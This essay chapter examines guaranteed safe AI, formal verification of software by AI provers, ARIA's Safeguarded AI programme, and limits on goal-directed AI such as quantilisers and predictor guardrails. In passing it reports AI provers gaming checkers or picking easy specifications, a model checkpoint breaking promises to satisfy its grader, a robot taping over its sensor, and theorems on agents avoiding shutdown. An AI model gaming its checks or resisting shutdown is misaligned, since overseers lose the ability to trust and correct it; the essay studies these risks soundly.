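Ammann presents guaranteed safe AI as a way to contain systems that may be able to exploit human psychology. In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a commenter asked how anyone would soundly overapproximate human psychology, or specify that an AI does not exploit it. The commenter also asked how much valuable work would be left if such AIs were used only for tasks with formally verifiable solutions. Ammann concedes that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what particular individuals do, but says it suits areas with good scientific models, such as electricity grids and supply chains.

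Software is far easier to model than people, but a commenter on Dickson's essay showed that similar problems arise with software too. A proof that a program never sends a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server needs a world model that includes that server. If the modelled server can do anything, every request might cause harm. If it works as its manual describes, the bug doesn't exist in the model, and the proof can't rule out triggering it. Including the server's actual code would work, but the program may contact millions of servers whose code is secret.

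Proving that the program itself resists attack is much easier. That proof needs the program's code and has to cover every input, but it doesn't depend on who sends the input or why. Omohundro's main aim is therefore to verify the infrastructure that AIs might attack. If the owner of the database server proves it secure, the AI's developer no longer has to prove that the AI won't break it. But existing servers remain vulnerable until their owners replace them.

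#### Initial conditions

Even with good physical laws, modelling the world requires data about its initial state. Dickson cites a 2024 project that produced 1.4 petabytes of data by mapping about a millionth of a human brain. At that rate, mapping a whole brain would produce over a million petabytes.

Ammann replies that exact starting data matter only for exact predictions. A model can be used to prove that the water level stays below 50 metres given only that it starts between 40 and 41. This is right for systems in which small differences stay small, but in a chaotic system they grow. If an uncertainty of one millimetre doubles at every step, it exceeds a kilometre after 20 steps, and a sound bound has to widen with it. Ammann therefore limits the approach to areas that chaotic behaviour doesn't dominate.

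#### The strength of the guarantee

Dickson accuses supporters of promising a failure rate of zero when the most anyone can get is a rough estimate. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on ARIA's programme, replied that the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues bounds the probability of failure without guaranteeing that it is zero. Ammann likewise distinguishes proofs that something never happens from proofs that its probability is below some number and proofs that an estimate will become accurate with enough computation.

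Both sides are partly right, because they are discussing different papers. Tegmark and Omohundro do write of AIs that never lie, never escape and never invent bioweapons. Dickson also argues well against the weaker version by pointing out that a 1% chance of making a pathogen is far too high when an attacker is trying to make one. The attacker can try repeatedly, so a useful bound has to cover all the attempts together. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%.

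Omohundro pointed to bridges as evidence that ordinary engineering models are much better than rough estimates. Engineers follow precise design rules, and bridges can stand for centuries. Another participant replied that the rules work because engineers want their bridges to stand, and that someone who wanted a bridge to fall could follow every rule and exploit what the rules leave out. An optimiser searching for the cheapest design that satisfies the rules is likely to find one that exploits their weakest points, even without malice.

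The level of detail in the model also matters. In the same discussion, Omohundro mentioned the container ship that lost power in 2024 and destroyed a bridge in Baltimore. A commenter asked how anyone could prove that a ship won't lose power. The proof is hopelessly complicated at the level of atoms and trivial on a circuit diagram, because power sources on circuit diagrams don't fail. Omohundro agreed that proofs can't prevent physical failures but thought they could bound their probability. Such a bound depends on measured failure rates, and so on the ship being maintained as well as it was when those rates were measured.

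#### Inspecting the machine

Suppose a synthesiser arrives with a valid proof that it can't make smallpox. Dickson asks how the buyer can know that the proof describes this particular machine, with these circuits and no hidden backdoor. Checking might mean taking the machine apart. A user can't take apart a chatbot on a distant server, so Dickson expects proofs about deployed systems to need intensive and continuous inspection.

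Ammann responds by proposing to bind the proof to the system with cryptography, on tamper-resistant hardware. Omohundro describes devices that erase their secret keys when they detect interference, and can then no longer pass as genuine. With these methods, a quick signature check could replace many inspections. But the signature shows only that the chip holds the right key. Somebody still has to check that the factory built the chip to the verified design, so Dickson's objection still applies in a weaker form.

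#### Where the disagreement stands

Some critics are harsher than Dickson. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one reader called it "risible" to claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible. Another agreed that most of the plan was in its infancy but thought the part about software security worth saving. The second view is reasonable, because the replies to critics are stronger where the specification is about a machine, such as a synthesiser's lock or a server's defences, than where it is about people.

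### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put more money into these ideas than most funders, budgeting £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. Dalrymple published the original plan in early 2024. It aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a gatekeeper that checks proofs.

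In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled a competition to choose a team to develop specialised AI for writing models and proofs. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway.

Ammann, who has since become programme director, set out the new plan in May 2026. *Safeguarded AI* reports that the £18 million earmarked for machine learning has gone to verification tools instead. A gatekeeper protects people only from the AIs that developers put behind it, and Ammann judges that timely international agreement on one has become less likely. The programme therefore now concentrates on making society more resilient.

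The programme runs until the end of 2027 and has these aims:

- a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, physical processes, chance and neural networks;
- an open-source platform on which many AI agents can build models and proofs in parallel, and which can refuse to store a claim without a valid proof;
- ways for a small human team to write and audit the specifications for a much larger number of agents;
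- fair methods for deciding which risks are acceptable, and for persuading outsiders that a proof is about the system in front of them;
- applications, starting with cybersecurity and later extending to areas such as energy, transport and medical devices.

The platform also stores certificates for systems that are too complicated for a handwritten proof. The standard example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until the system settles. If a controller halves the error x at every step, x² falls to a quarter of its previous value each time, which proves that the error tends to zero. For a power grid, a neural network might propose the function and a small trusted program would check it.

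The programme has few finished applications so far, but the theory is further along. In April 2026 Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who both lead projects in the programme, published a paper on combining Lyapunov functions for the parts of a system into one for the whole. Ammann cites an earlier American programme, HACMS, as evidence that verified software can resist real attacks. Its verified components withstood professional attackers on systems that included a helicopter.

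The new plan is easier to defend than the old one, partly because it requires less of the specification. Ammann notes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust depends on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people still have to check. Making proofs easier to find therefore makes the fourth premise more important but no easier to satisfy.

In 2025 Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Its specification could be short and precise, such as that no message gets through without a valid key. The firewall would block an intruder's command to open a floodgate but pass the same command from an AI that the water company had authorised to send it.

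## The cost of proofs and what must still be trusted

The firewall that Dalrymple proposed is a small program with a short specification. The fifth premise of the argument for relying on proofs requires that developers can afford proofs about an entire AI system, and that the proofs hold for the system that actually runs. A few years ago the cost alone would have ruled this out. AI now writes proofs so cheaply that, for many programs, the assumptions behind the proofs are a larger problem than the cost.

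### Proofs written by people

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof of its correctness in 2009. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the work took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. That is 23 lines of proof for each line of code, or about two lines of verified code per person per working day. At the same rate, a training library of a million lines would take 2,300 person-years.

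A second kernel would have taken less work, because Klein's team spent much of the time on tools that later projects could reuse. The proof also exposed 144 defects in the C code, beyond the 16 that testing had already found.

CompCert is a compiler that translates C into machine code. Xavier Leroy's group proved in Coq that the machine code behaves as the C program should, which took roughly six person-years. The proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

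Both teams chose programs that were small and changed slowly. Whenever verified code changes, somebody has to repair the proof, and the software that trains large models changes every day.

### Proofs written by AI

Proof checkers suit language models well. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model can try again.

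In the same year, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues used a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications to measure how often ordinary language models could turn a specification into code with a valid proof. The models succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, 44% in Rust (with a verifier called Verus) and 27% in Lean. Dafny passes much of the proof to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model has to write more of the steps itself. The problems also differed between languages, so the percentages don't measure the difficulty of the languages alone.

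Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, describe how people and AI divided the work in early 2026. They translated eight pieces of cryptographic Rust code into Lean and gave some of the proofs to AI. The AI reliably handled routine steps, such as splitting a proof into cases, but people still had to write the specifications and find the loop invariants.

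The part about invariants soon went out of date. A proof that a program never crashes on inputs of any length up to some large limit needs an invariant for almost every loop, and by October AI was producing such proofs in bulk.

#### The compiled code of 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a verification company.

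The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program a stream of random inputs and check for crashes, but only on the inputs tried. Claude's proofs show that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion, on every input under 64 MB. The proofs cover 239 test entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

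The theorems are about a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. Most servers and phones use other kinds of processor, so few users run the exact machine code in the proofs. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs also don't cover problems caused by several threads running at once, dynamic linking (loading shared code when the program starts) or hardware faults.

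Reports differ on how long the proofs are. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (OpenNET and Smith, 2026) gives 180 million lines of Rocq, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives a billion. OpenNET also gives about 600,000 lines for a binary with 18,000 instructions. If each of the 239 entry points has its own binary of about that size, the total is about 143 million lines. A billion lines would mean more than four million per entry point, so 180 million is much more plausible. Keles may have included drafts or other proofs from the project.

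At 600,000 lines per binary, there are 33 lines of proof for every machine instruction.

A proof attempt fails where the program can crash, so the project also found bugs. Claude found hundreds that fuzzing had missed and wrote fixes for them. One was in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, where certain inputs could overflow a buffer.

Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for the format. This is a stronger property than never crashing, which a decompression library could satisfy by returning an empty file for every input.

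#### Signal

In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) went further and proved properties that users care about for libsignal, the code behind the encrypted messaging protocol Signal. These properties include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys can't read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means that later messages become secret again after a theft.

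An AI agent drafted the specifications with human guidance. Other agents then worked on the proofs without help, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification. The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on 26,000 trusted lines, which contain the specifications and a model of the processor. The proofs are about the unmodified program's machine code for 64-bit Arm, which most phones use.

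The 250 to 1 ratio of proofs to trusted part makes the proofs far easier to audit. A reviewer who reads 100 lines an hour would need over 30 years of full-time work to read the proofs, but about six and a half weeks to read the trusted part. Six weeks is reasonable for a program that protects many people's messages, but it would be a serious burden for a program that changes every week.

Work on ordinary desktop and server processors is at an earlier stage. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reports a proof that covers a whole Linux process on an x86 processor, which Leip believes is the first public proof of its kind.

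#### Fermat's Last Theorem

The best public figures on the time and computation that large proofs require come from mathematics. Anthropic had Claude write a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had expected to take years. Dozens of agents finished it in 11 days, with only occasional high-level instructions from one researcher. They wrote 13 million lines and used about six billion output tokens. Anthropic then rechecked all 29,511 theorems that the final one depends on.

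At an illustrative price of $25 per million output tokens, the run would have cost about $150,000. It used around 460 tokens per line, so a proof as long as seL4's would take about 92 million tokens, or $2,300. Lines of proof vary greatly in difficulty, and the estimate leaves out the cost of input tokens. But even if it is too low by a factor of 100, the proof would cost far less than 20 person-years of work.

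*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* describes a 2026 project in which a single specialist used a fleet of AI agents to build a verified stack, meaning several layers of software and hardware connected by proofs. Such stacks had previously taken expert teams years to build. The paper's main conclusion is that proofs now save time, because AI writes code faster than anyone can review it. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one person who already knew formal methods well, and the paper does not claim that others could do the same.

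### What must still be trusted

Engineers who use a proof assistant call everything a proof takes for granted its trusted base. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality, and points out that a substantial gap separates each from the next. A proof connects the specification to a mathematical model of the implementation. The trusted base for a training system includes at least the following.

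| Item | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Specification | It describes the training run that the developer wanted |
| Proof checker | It rejects every invalid proof |
| Axioms | The facts assumed without proof are consistent and true |
| Translator and compiler | The machine code does what the verified source code describes |
| Numerical libraries | The fast arithmetic agrees with the arithmetic in the theorem |
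| Hardware | The chips carry out instructions as documented |
| Environment | The operating system, network and storage behave as the proof assumes |

Proofs can remove items from this list. A proof about machine code, for example, removes the need to trust the compiler. Every item on the list has failed in at least one documented case.

**Specification.** WPA2, a Wi-Fi security standard, sets up its keys through an exchange of messages. Researchers had proved that this exchange was secure, but in 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found an attack on it. An attacker could make a device reinstall a key it had already used, which reset a counter and exposed some of the traffic. The proof was valid, but its model didn't include the moment at which a device installs the key.

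An old version of the Coq proof checker had a fast evaluator that mishandled types with more than 255 constructors (the basic ways to build a value of the type). Users exploited this to prove a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. A mathematician is unlikely to do this by accident, but an AI rewarded for accepted proofs has more reason to find such a bug.

Using several independent checkers reduces this risk. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that six checkers have accepted Claude's 17.4-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A bug in one checker would not get a false proof through all six, though they might share a mistake.

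**Axioms.** The first draft of Certigrad, the verified training system from 2017, had unsound axioms about integrals.

**Translator and compiler.** Klaus and colleagues used two tools to translate Rust into Lean. Other researchers had found that one of them, Hax, sometimes changes a program's meaning, so Klaus and colleagues used it only for simple functions that it translates reliably. Compiled Lean programs also depend on a runtime, which is supporting code that handles tasks such as memory management. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib and finding a buffer overflow in that runtime.

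CompCert's history is more encouraging. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested C compilers with millions of random programs and found bugs in all of them, including a few in the parts of CompCert that its proof didn't then cover. They used six years of processor time looking for programs that the verified part translated wrongly, and found none.

**Numerical libraries.** In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard found images that fooled image classifiers within regions where an exact verifier had certified the classifiers as robust. The verifier and the classifiers both used rounded arithmetic, but the proofs assumed exact arithmetic.

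**Hardware.** When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs, unexpected problems, mostly hardware faults, interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. Silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error, caused six of the interruptions. No proof about the training code would have prevented these errors, and the six cases include only the corruption that somebody noticed.

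Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems in 2017 and found 16 bugs. Most were in the unverified code that connected the systems to the network and the disk, and the others were in the specifications and the verification tools. They found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered.

Keles is optimistic about formal verification but is not immediately reassured when someone says they have formally verified a system, because people use the phrase to mean many different things. This caution is right until they state the specification and the trusted base. Yang and Fonseca's results suggest that proofs remove nearly all the bugs from the code they cover. Attackers, and perhaps capable AI agents, will then look for bugs in whatever the proofs do not cover.

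### Specifications become the hard part

Klein's team needed about four person-months to write the main specification of seL4 and 20 person-years (240 person-months) for the proof. The specification was less than 2% of the combined effort. If AI reduces the proof effort by a factor of a thousand, to about a quarter of a person-month, the specification becomes 94% of the total. Reducing the proof effort further could then save at most the remaining 6%.

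The specification of Fermat's Last Theorem is unusually easy to check. It is one line long: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Anyone who knows school algebra can see that this is the right statement. Signal's 26,000 trusted lines are much harder to judge. Mike Dodds of the verification company Galois argues in *Specifications Don't Exist* that most software has no specification.

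Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how an Anthropic engineer had Claude formalise part of the company's own software and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They welcome the result but point out that finding bugs this way doesn't establish whether the code is correct. The answer depends on whether the formal model and the specification are right, and Claude had written both.

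#### Specifications written by AI

Suppose a shop gives a discount on orders of £100 or more, but a programmer has written the condition as "more than £100". An AI that writes the specification by reading the code will probably copy the error. The proof then succeeds, even though a customer who spends exactly £100 still pays the full price.

A specification can also be true but too weak. Klaus and colleagues studied a function that decides how many times to halve a set of data in one round of a cryptographic protocol. An AI prover called Aleph proved that the answer never exceeds either a fixed maximum or the number of halvings left. Both properties matter for security, but a function that always returned zero would also satisfy them, and the protocol would then never finish. Klaus and colleagues did not present the two theorems as a complete specification, but a manager told only that AI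 had verified the function might assume the specification was complete.

Errors of this kind are common even in mathematics, where specifications are short. Novaknown reports that about 38 (13%) of 290 files that OpenAI released in October 2026 did not state the theorem claimed in their paper, even though Lean's proof checker had accepted them. If developers train an AI to produce accepted proofs and also let it write the specifications, they reward it for choosing statements that are easy to prove.

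#### Testing a specification

Nobody can prove that a specification matches what people want, because the proof would need another specification of what they want. But there are several good ways to test the original specification.

- Give it programs that are known to be wrong. If the routine that returns an empty list passes a specification for sorting, the specification is too weak.
- Check that its conditions can all hold at once. A theorem about every x that is below 3 and above 5 is true of any program, because there is no such x.
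- Prove consequences that ought to follow. From the specification of a bank transfer, it should follow that the total amount of money stays the same.
- Compare it with a statement that somebody else wrote. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a program confirmed that Claude's statement matched the one already in Lean's mathematical library.
- Run it against a program that people already trust.

Anthropic and Theorem used the last method on an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) for part of the Python language. Claude wrote the interpreter in Rust and proved that it follows a formal description of Python. To check the description, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new and standard interpreters. According to OpenNET, the results agreed in 99.95% of cases. The remaining 850 or so were known edge cases.

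These tests work because people already know what a sorted list is and how Python behaves. They are much weaker for a requirement such as "the agent does no harm", because there is no reference program to compare it with.

### A frontier training stack

A frontier training run uses far more software than any of these projects covered. A developer's Python code calls a library that computes gradients, which calls fast GPU programs. Other software moves data between tens of thousands of chips, and all of it depends on compilers, drivers, operating systems and the chips' firmware. Nobody has published a verification of a whole stack like this. TorchLean proves that the mathematics of the gradients is right, but it assumes that the fast GPU programs match their descriptions.

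The recent successes with machine code don't transfer easily to GPUs. Claude's proofs about the 123 libraries exclude threads, and a GPU runs many thousands of threads at once. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders, and a proof has to cover all of them. A proof about machine code also needs an exact description of every instruction, and Nvidia doesn't publish a complete one for its GPUs.

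AI may well overcome these obstacles, given how quickly it made proofs about ordinary programs practical. The natural theorem to prove would be that the final parameters are the ones a stated algorithm produces from stated data. That would rule out software bugs that quietly spoil a run, and would make it much harder for an intruder, or an AI working on the code, to tamper with training unnoticed. It still wouldn't show that the trained model is safe, because a correct training algorithm can produce a dangerous model.

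Smaller parts of the stack are more realistic targets for now. *AI Security Priorities* ranks formal verification ninth among its priorities, and argues that verifying only some components, such as the access controls, would still substantially reduce the ways an AI agent could exploit the system.

Work has just begun on verifying the software that runs models for users after training. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project with collaborators at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL, which aims to build this software with machine-checked guarantees. ARIA is funding it under the Safeguarded AI programme's new focus on cybersecurity, on the principle that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". Many customers' requests pass through the same GPU, so a mistake in the software could reveal one customer's data to another. An attacker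 who crashed the software could also cut off every business that relies on it. A proof that requests stay separate would not restrict what the model writes, so it would still hold if an answer helped someone commit a crime.

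## Limits on goal-directed behaviour compared with proofs

A proof that Keystone keeps customers' requests apart does not restrict what the model writes. The rules that proofs were supposed to replace would limit which goals the AI may pursue, how hard it may optimise, or whether it may act at all. People who favour such rules worry less about bugs than about an AI competently pursuing the wrong goal, which a proof that the optimiser works correctly would not prevent.

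### Why limit goals at all?

The usual reason is instrumental convergence, the idea that a few intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and gaining resources, help with almost any final goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of this for Markov decision processes, the same models that verified planners use.

In a small example based on Pac-Man, the game can end in three ways. A ghost eats Pac-Man at once, or Pac-Man survives and reaches either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the rewards 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. In two of them, being eaten earns 10, so the optimal policy is to die. In the other four, the optimal policy is to survive, because survival can lead to either of the other two endings.

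The general proof starts with any reward function that makes shutdown optimal and swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for some state in which a running agent could stay. The new function makes staying on optimal, and different functions remain different after the swap. So among all the rearrangements of a reward function, at least as many favour staying on as favour shutdown. This is the sense in which "most" reward functions favour staying on. The result applies to agents that maximise their long-run average reward.

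Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the reward per step that an optimal agent could get afterwards, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has power 1/2, because the agent can only get that state's reward. A state from which the agent can move to any of n states and stay there has power n/(n + 1), which is 2/3 for two states and 0.99 for 99.

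The theorems assume finitely many states, an agent that always knows which state it is in, and a perfectly optimal policy. They also count every rearrangement of the rewards equally, although designers choose rewards with some care. Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. They only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at other agents' expense.

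*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. It requires only that a change of objective can redirect the agent from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. The result therefore covers even agents that pick the worst outcome or pick at random. In the Pac-Man example, the optimal agent, the worst possible agent and the random agent all survive two thirds of the time, averaged over the six orders. This makes the result less alarming than its title suggests, because choosing at random is not what people mean by power-seeking. The agent must still be capable of reaching the larger set. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an older learning algorithm called DQN never leaves the first room, so no choice of reward could send it anywhere else.

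Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges the counting argument. If designers replaced the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave, the same theorem would imply that most reward functions favour going to Dreamland. Either designers have a very easy fix, or a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, and the number of states is not a good guide to behaviour.

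Thorstad adds that we can learn little about an actual agent from rearranged values. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could not easily have held the opposite values. Avoiding shutdown also falls far short of disempowering humanity. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer others to interact with.

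These objections are sound against anyone who treats the theorems as a forecast. Thorstad is less convincing in suggesting that language models' good grasp of morality will keep their goals from going badly wrong. In the honesty experiment, the late o3 checkpoint usually broke an explicit promise if it had learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in instrumental convergence, and argues that the idea predicts behaviour better when agents have a chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. That would make limits most useful for the most capable systems. The argument for limits doesn't depend on what most objectives would lead an agent to do, because one bad objective is enough to cause problems if a developer deploys it, as with the cleaning robot that taped over its sensor.

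### Systems that advise but do not act

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested in 2011 that advanced AI could be a tool instead of an agent. An agent works out which action scores highest and carries it out. A tool does the same calculation but displays the answer, as Google Maps does with routes, and a person decides what to do. Both could run the same verified code to find the highest-scoring action and differ only in what they do with the result. Karnofsky thought that a tool would have no reason to trick its users.

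Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in 2012 that the display step hides much of the difficulty. If the tool recommends a protein as a cancer drug, no user can check by hand how the protein will fold, so the tool has to select an explanation by some criterion. If the criterion is the user's approval, the tool will favour explanations that sound good. If it is how well the user's beliefs match reality, changing reality to fit those beliefs might be easier than explaining it. Yudkowsky concluded that building a safe tool takes much the same expertise as building a safe agent.

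This argument is right about the specification, since advice is a kind of action, but it undervalues the role of the person who has to read the plan and carry it out. Relying on that person makes the plan take effect more slowly, and the person can refuse.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that competition will remove people from AI systems' decisions. If human review takes up half the time a trading system needs to reach a decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed. People may also stop contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", where each player has a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Branwen, human errors increasingly decided the games, and some were as trivial as a misclick.

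Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always decline to act and just answer questions, so with enough training the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. Often it will be better, because it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a chemist wants to know at which of 1,024 temperature settings a material starts to fail. A program that picks each test after seeing the last result can halve the range every time and needs 10 tests, whereas someone who has to choose all the tests in advance needs 1,023.

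The spread of coding agents that run their own commands suggests that Branwen was right about the economics. But the argument assumes that developers are free to choose between building tools and building agents. If agents outcompete tools, a developer who wants to build only tools needs a rule that binds its competitors, and Bengio and Cohen's proposed ban on long-term planning agents would be such a rule. Branwen's essay is a much stronger argument against voluntary limits than against legal ones.

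### Bounded goals and short horizons

Another kind of limit lets the AI act but gives it a goal that it can finish. Such a goal is harder to specify than it sounds. Suppose a travel agent's AI gets a score of 1 if its client has a hotel room on Friday and 0 otherwise, and any booking has a 1% chance of falling through. One booking gives an expected score of 0.99. A second, at another hotel, raises this to 0.9999, and a third to 0.999999. The score can't exceed 1, but each extra booking raises its expected value, so an AI that maximises expected score would book every hotel in town.

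A satisficer (a term the economist Herbert Simon introduced in 1956) accepts any plan whose expected score reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.99, one booking is enough, but so is booking every hotel or handing the job to a second AI that maximises. The rule does not favour the single booking over the other two plans. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers satisficers too. In the Pac-Man example with a threshold of 3, a satisficer that chooses at random among acceptable endings always survives if the 0 is assigned to the ghost. Otherwise, it survives half the time, so no order of the rewards makes it more likely to die than to survive.

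The designer could charge for each booking, which works as long as the price reflects everything that matters, including the inconvenience to other travellers. Alternatively, the designer could allow only one booking. This limit doesn't depend on the objective, and a proof assistant could check it.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects the general strategy of making agents optimise less strongly, because this would weaken their planning on every task and it does not expect the benefit to justify that loss. It is more favourable to myopic training, which never updates the model based on outcomes beyond a short horizon.

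The paper cites an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues in which a language model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the first step for success in the second, so it favours tests that are easy to pass. Under myopic training, the update for the first step depends only on whether an overseer approves of the tests. This avoided the multi-step cheating in the experiment, but it can't prevent cheating within a single step. It also gives up any long-term strategy whose value the overseer doesn't recognise. Because myopic training constrains only the training algorithm, the trained model might still be an inner optimiser with a longer horizon.

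### Quantilisers

Satisficing fails because it doesn't specify how to choose among acceptable plans. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantiliser, which does. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her proposal. A quantiliser needs an objective, a fraction q, and a base distribution D, which gives the probability that some trusted source, such as a human professional, would take each action. It ranks the actions by the objective and keeps the highest-scoring ones that together have probability q under D. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to its probability under D. With q = 1 it imitates the source, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser over the actions the source might take.

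Keeping only a fraction q of the distribution can multiply the probability of any action by at most 1/q. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states this as a lemma. If Q(a) is the probability that the quantiliser picks action a, then Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. For any cost c(a) that is never negative, it follows that

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a) = E_D[c]/q.

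The expected cost is at most 1/q times what it would be under the base distribution.

Suppose that one in a million of the plans a human engineer might produce would cause a disaster, and that q = 0.01. The quantiliser's risk is then at most

0.000001/0.01 = 0.0001,

or one in 10,000. It is that high only if every disastrous plan ranks in the top 1%. If disasters have nothing to do with the score, the risk stays at one in a million.

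In the cleaning robot example, suppose one human cleaner in 10,000 would tape over the dirt sensor. A quantiliser that picks a whole policy with q = 0.01 would do so at most 1% of the time, whereas the verified planner does it every time. The bound holds even if nobody anticipated the tape.

#### Where the bound stops helping

The theorem covers only a single choice. Suppose sabotage takes three steps, and an engineer would take each with an independent probability of 1%, so the whole sequence has a probability of one in a million. A quantiliser that picks complete plans with q = 0.01 carries out the sabotage at most once in 10,000 times. A quantiliser that picks each step separately, with the same q, can raise the probability of each step from 1% to 100%, making the sabotage certain. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. Even when a quantiliser picks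 complete plans, the risk adds up over many uses.

The bound also limits how capable the system can be. With q = 0.01, it performs roughly like the best of 100 attempts by the engineer. For the system to find a plan that the engineer would produce once in a billion attempts, q has to be about one in a billion. The base risk may then grow by a factor of a billion, so a base risk of one in a million no longer gives any guarantee.

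*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, which is safe even if nobody inspects the apples. It also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. In practice, the distribution would probably be a neural network trained to imitate people, and the network might be more dangerous than the people it imitates. To show with 99% confidence that fewer than one in a million of its plans are harmful, somebody would have to check more than four million of them and find none harmful.

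A satisficer might build a maximiser, but MIRI argues that a quantiliser will rarely do so if its base distribution D makes such delegation very unlikely. This follows from the theorem, because quantilising multiplies the probability of delegating by at most 1/q. Turner and Tadepalli's power-seeking theorem for quantilisers is not an objection either, because it assumes a base distribution that is uniform over outcomes. A distribution based on human behaviour would not be uniform, since a human engineer is far less likely to seize a power station than to write an ordinary report.

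The requirement that costs are never negative is more of a problem. Suppose half the actions in D do hidden good worth 100 and the other half do hidden harm worth 100. The average hidden effect is zero, but the objective might rank all the harmful actions first, in which case the quantiliser's average hidden effect is −100. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

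Carey also tested quantilisers on three games with deliberately poor objectives, using between 380 and 3,835 human demonstrations for each. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the flaws, for instance by trapping the ball between two bumpers in pinball to score indefinitely. Quantilisers did better than reinforcement learning on the true objective in all three games. Only one quantiliser was clearly better than plain imitation, in a game about a hopping robot. Quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game in which the theorem applied.

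### Predictors without goals

In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories that fit the data, and another would use those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in the same year to develop the idea.

Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for an ordinary agent. Suppose the agent proposes an action, and two theories fit the data. The first has a probability of 90% and puts the chance of harm at 0.01%. The second has a probability of 10% and puts it at 20%. The overall chance of harm is

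0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02009,

or about 2%, so a guardrail with a limit of 1% would block the action. A single best-guess model would have used the first theory and let it through.

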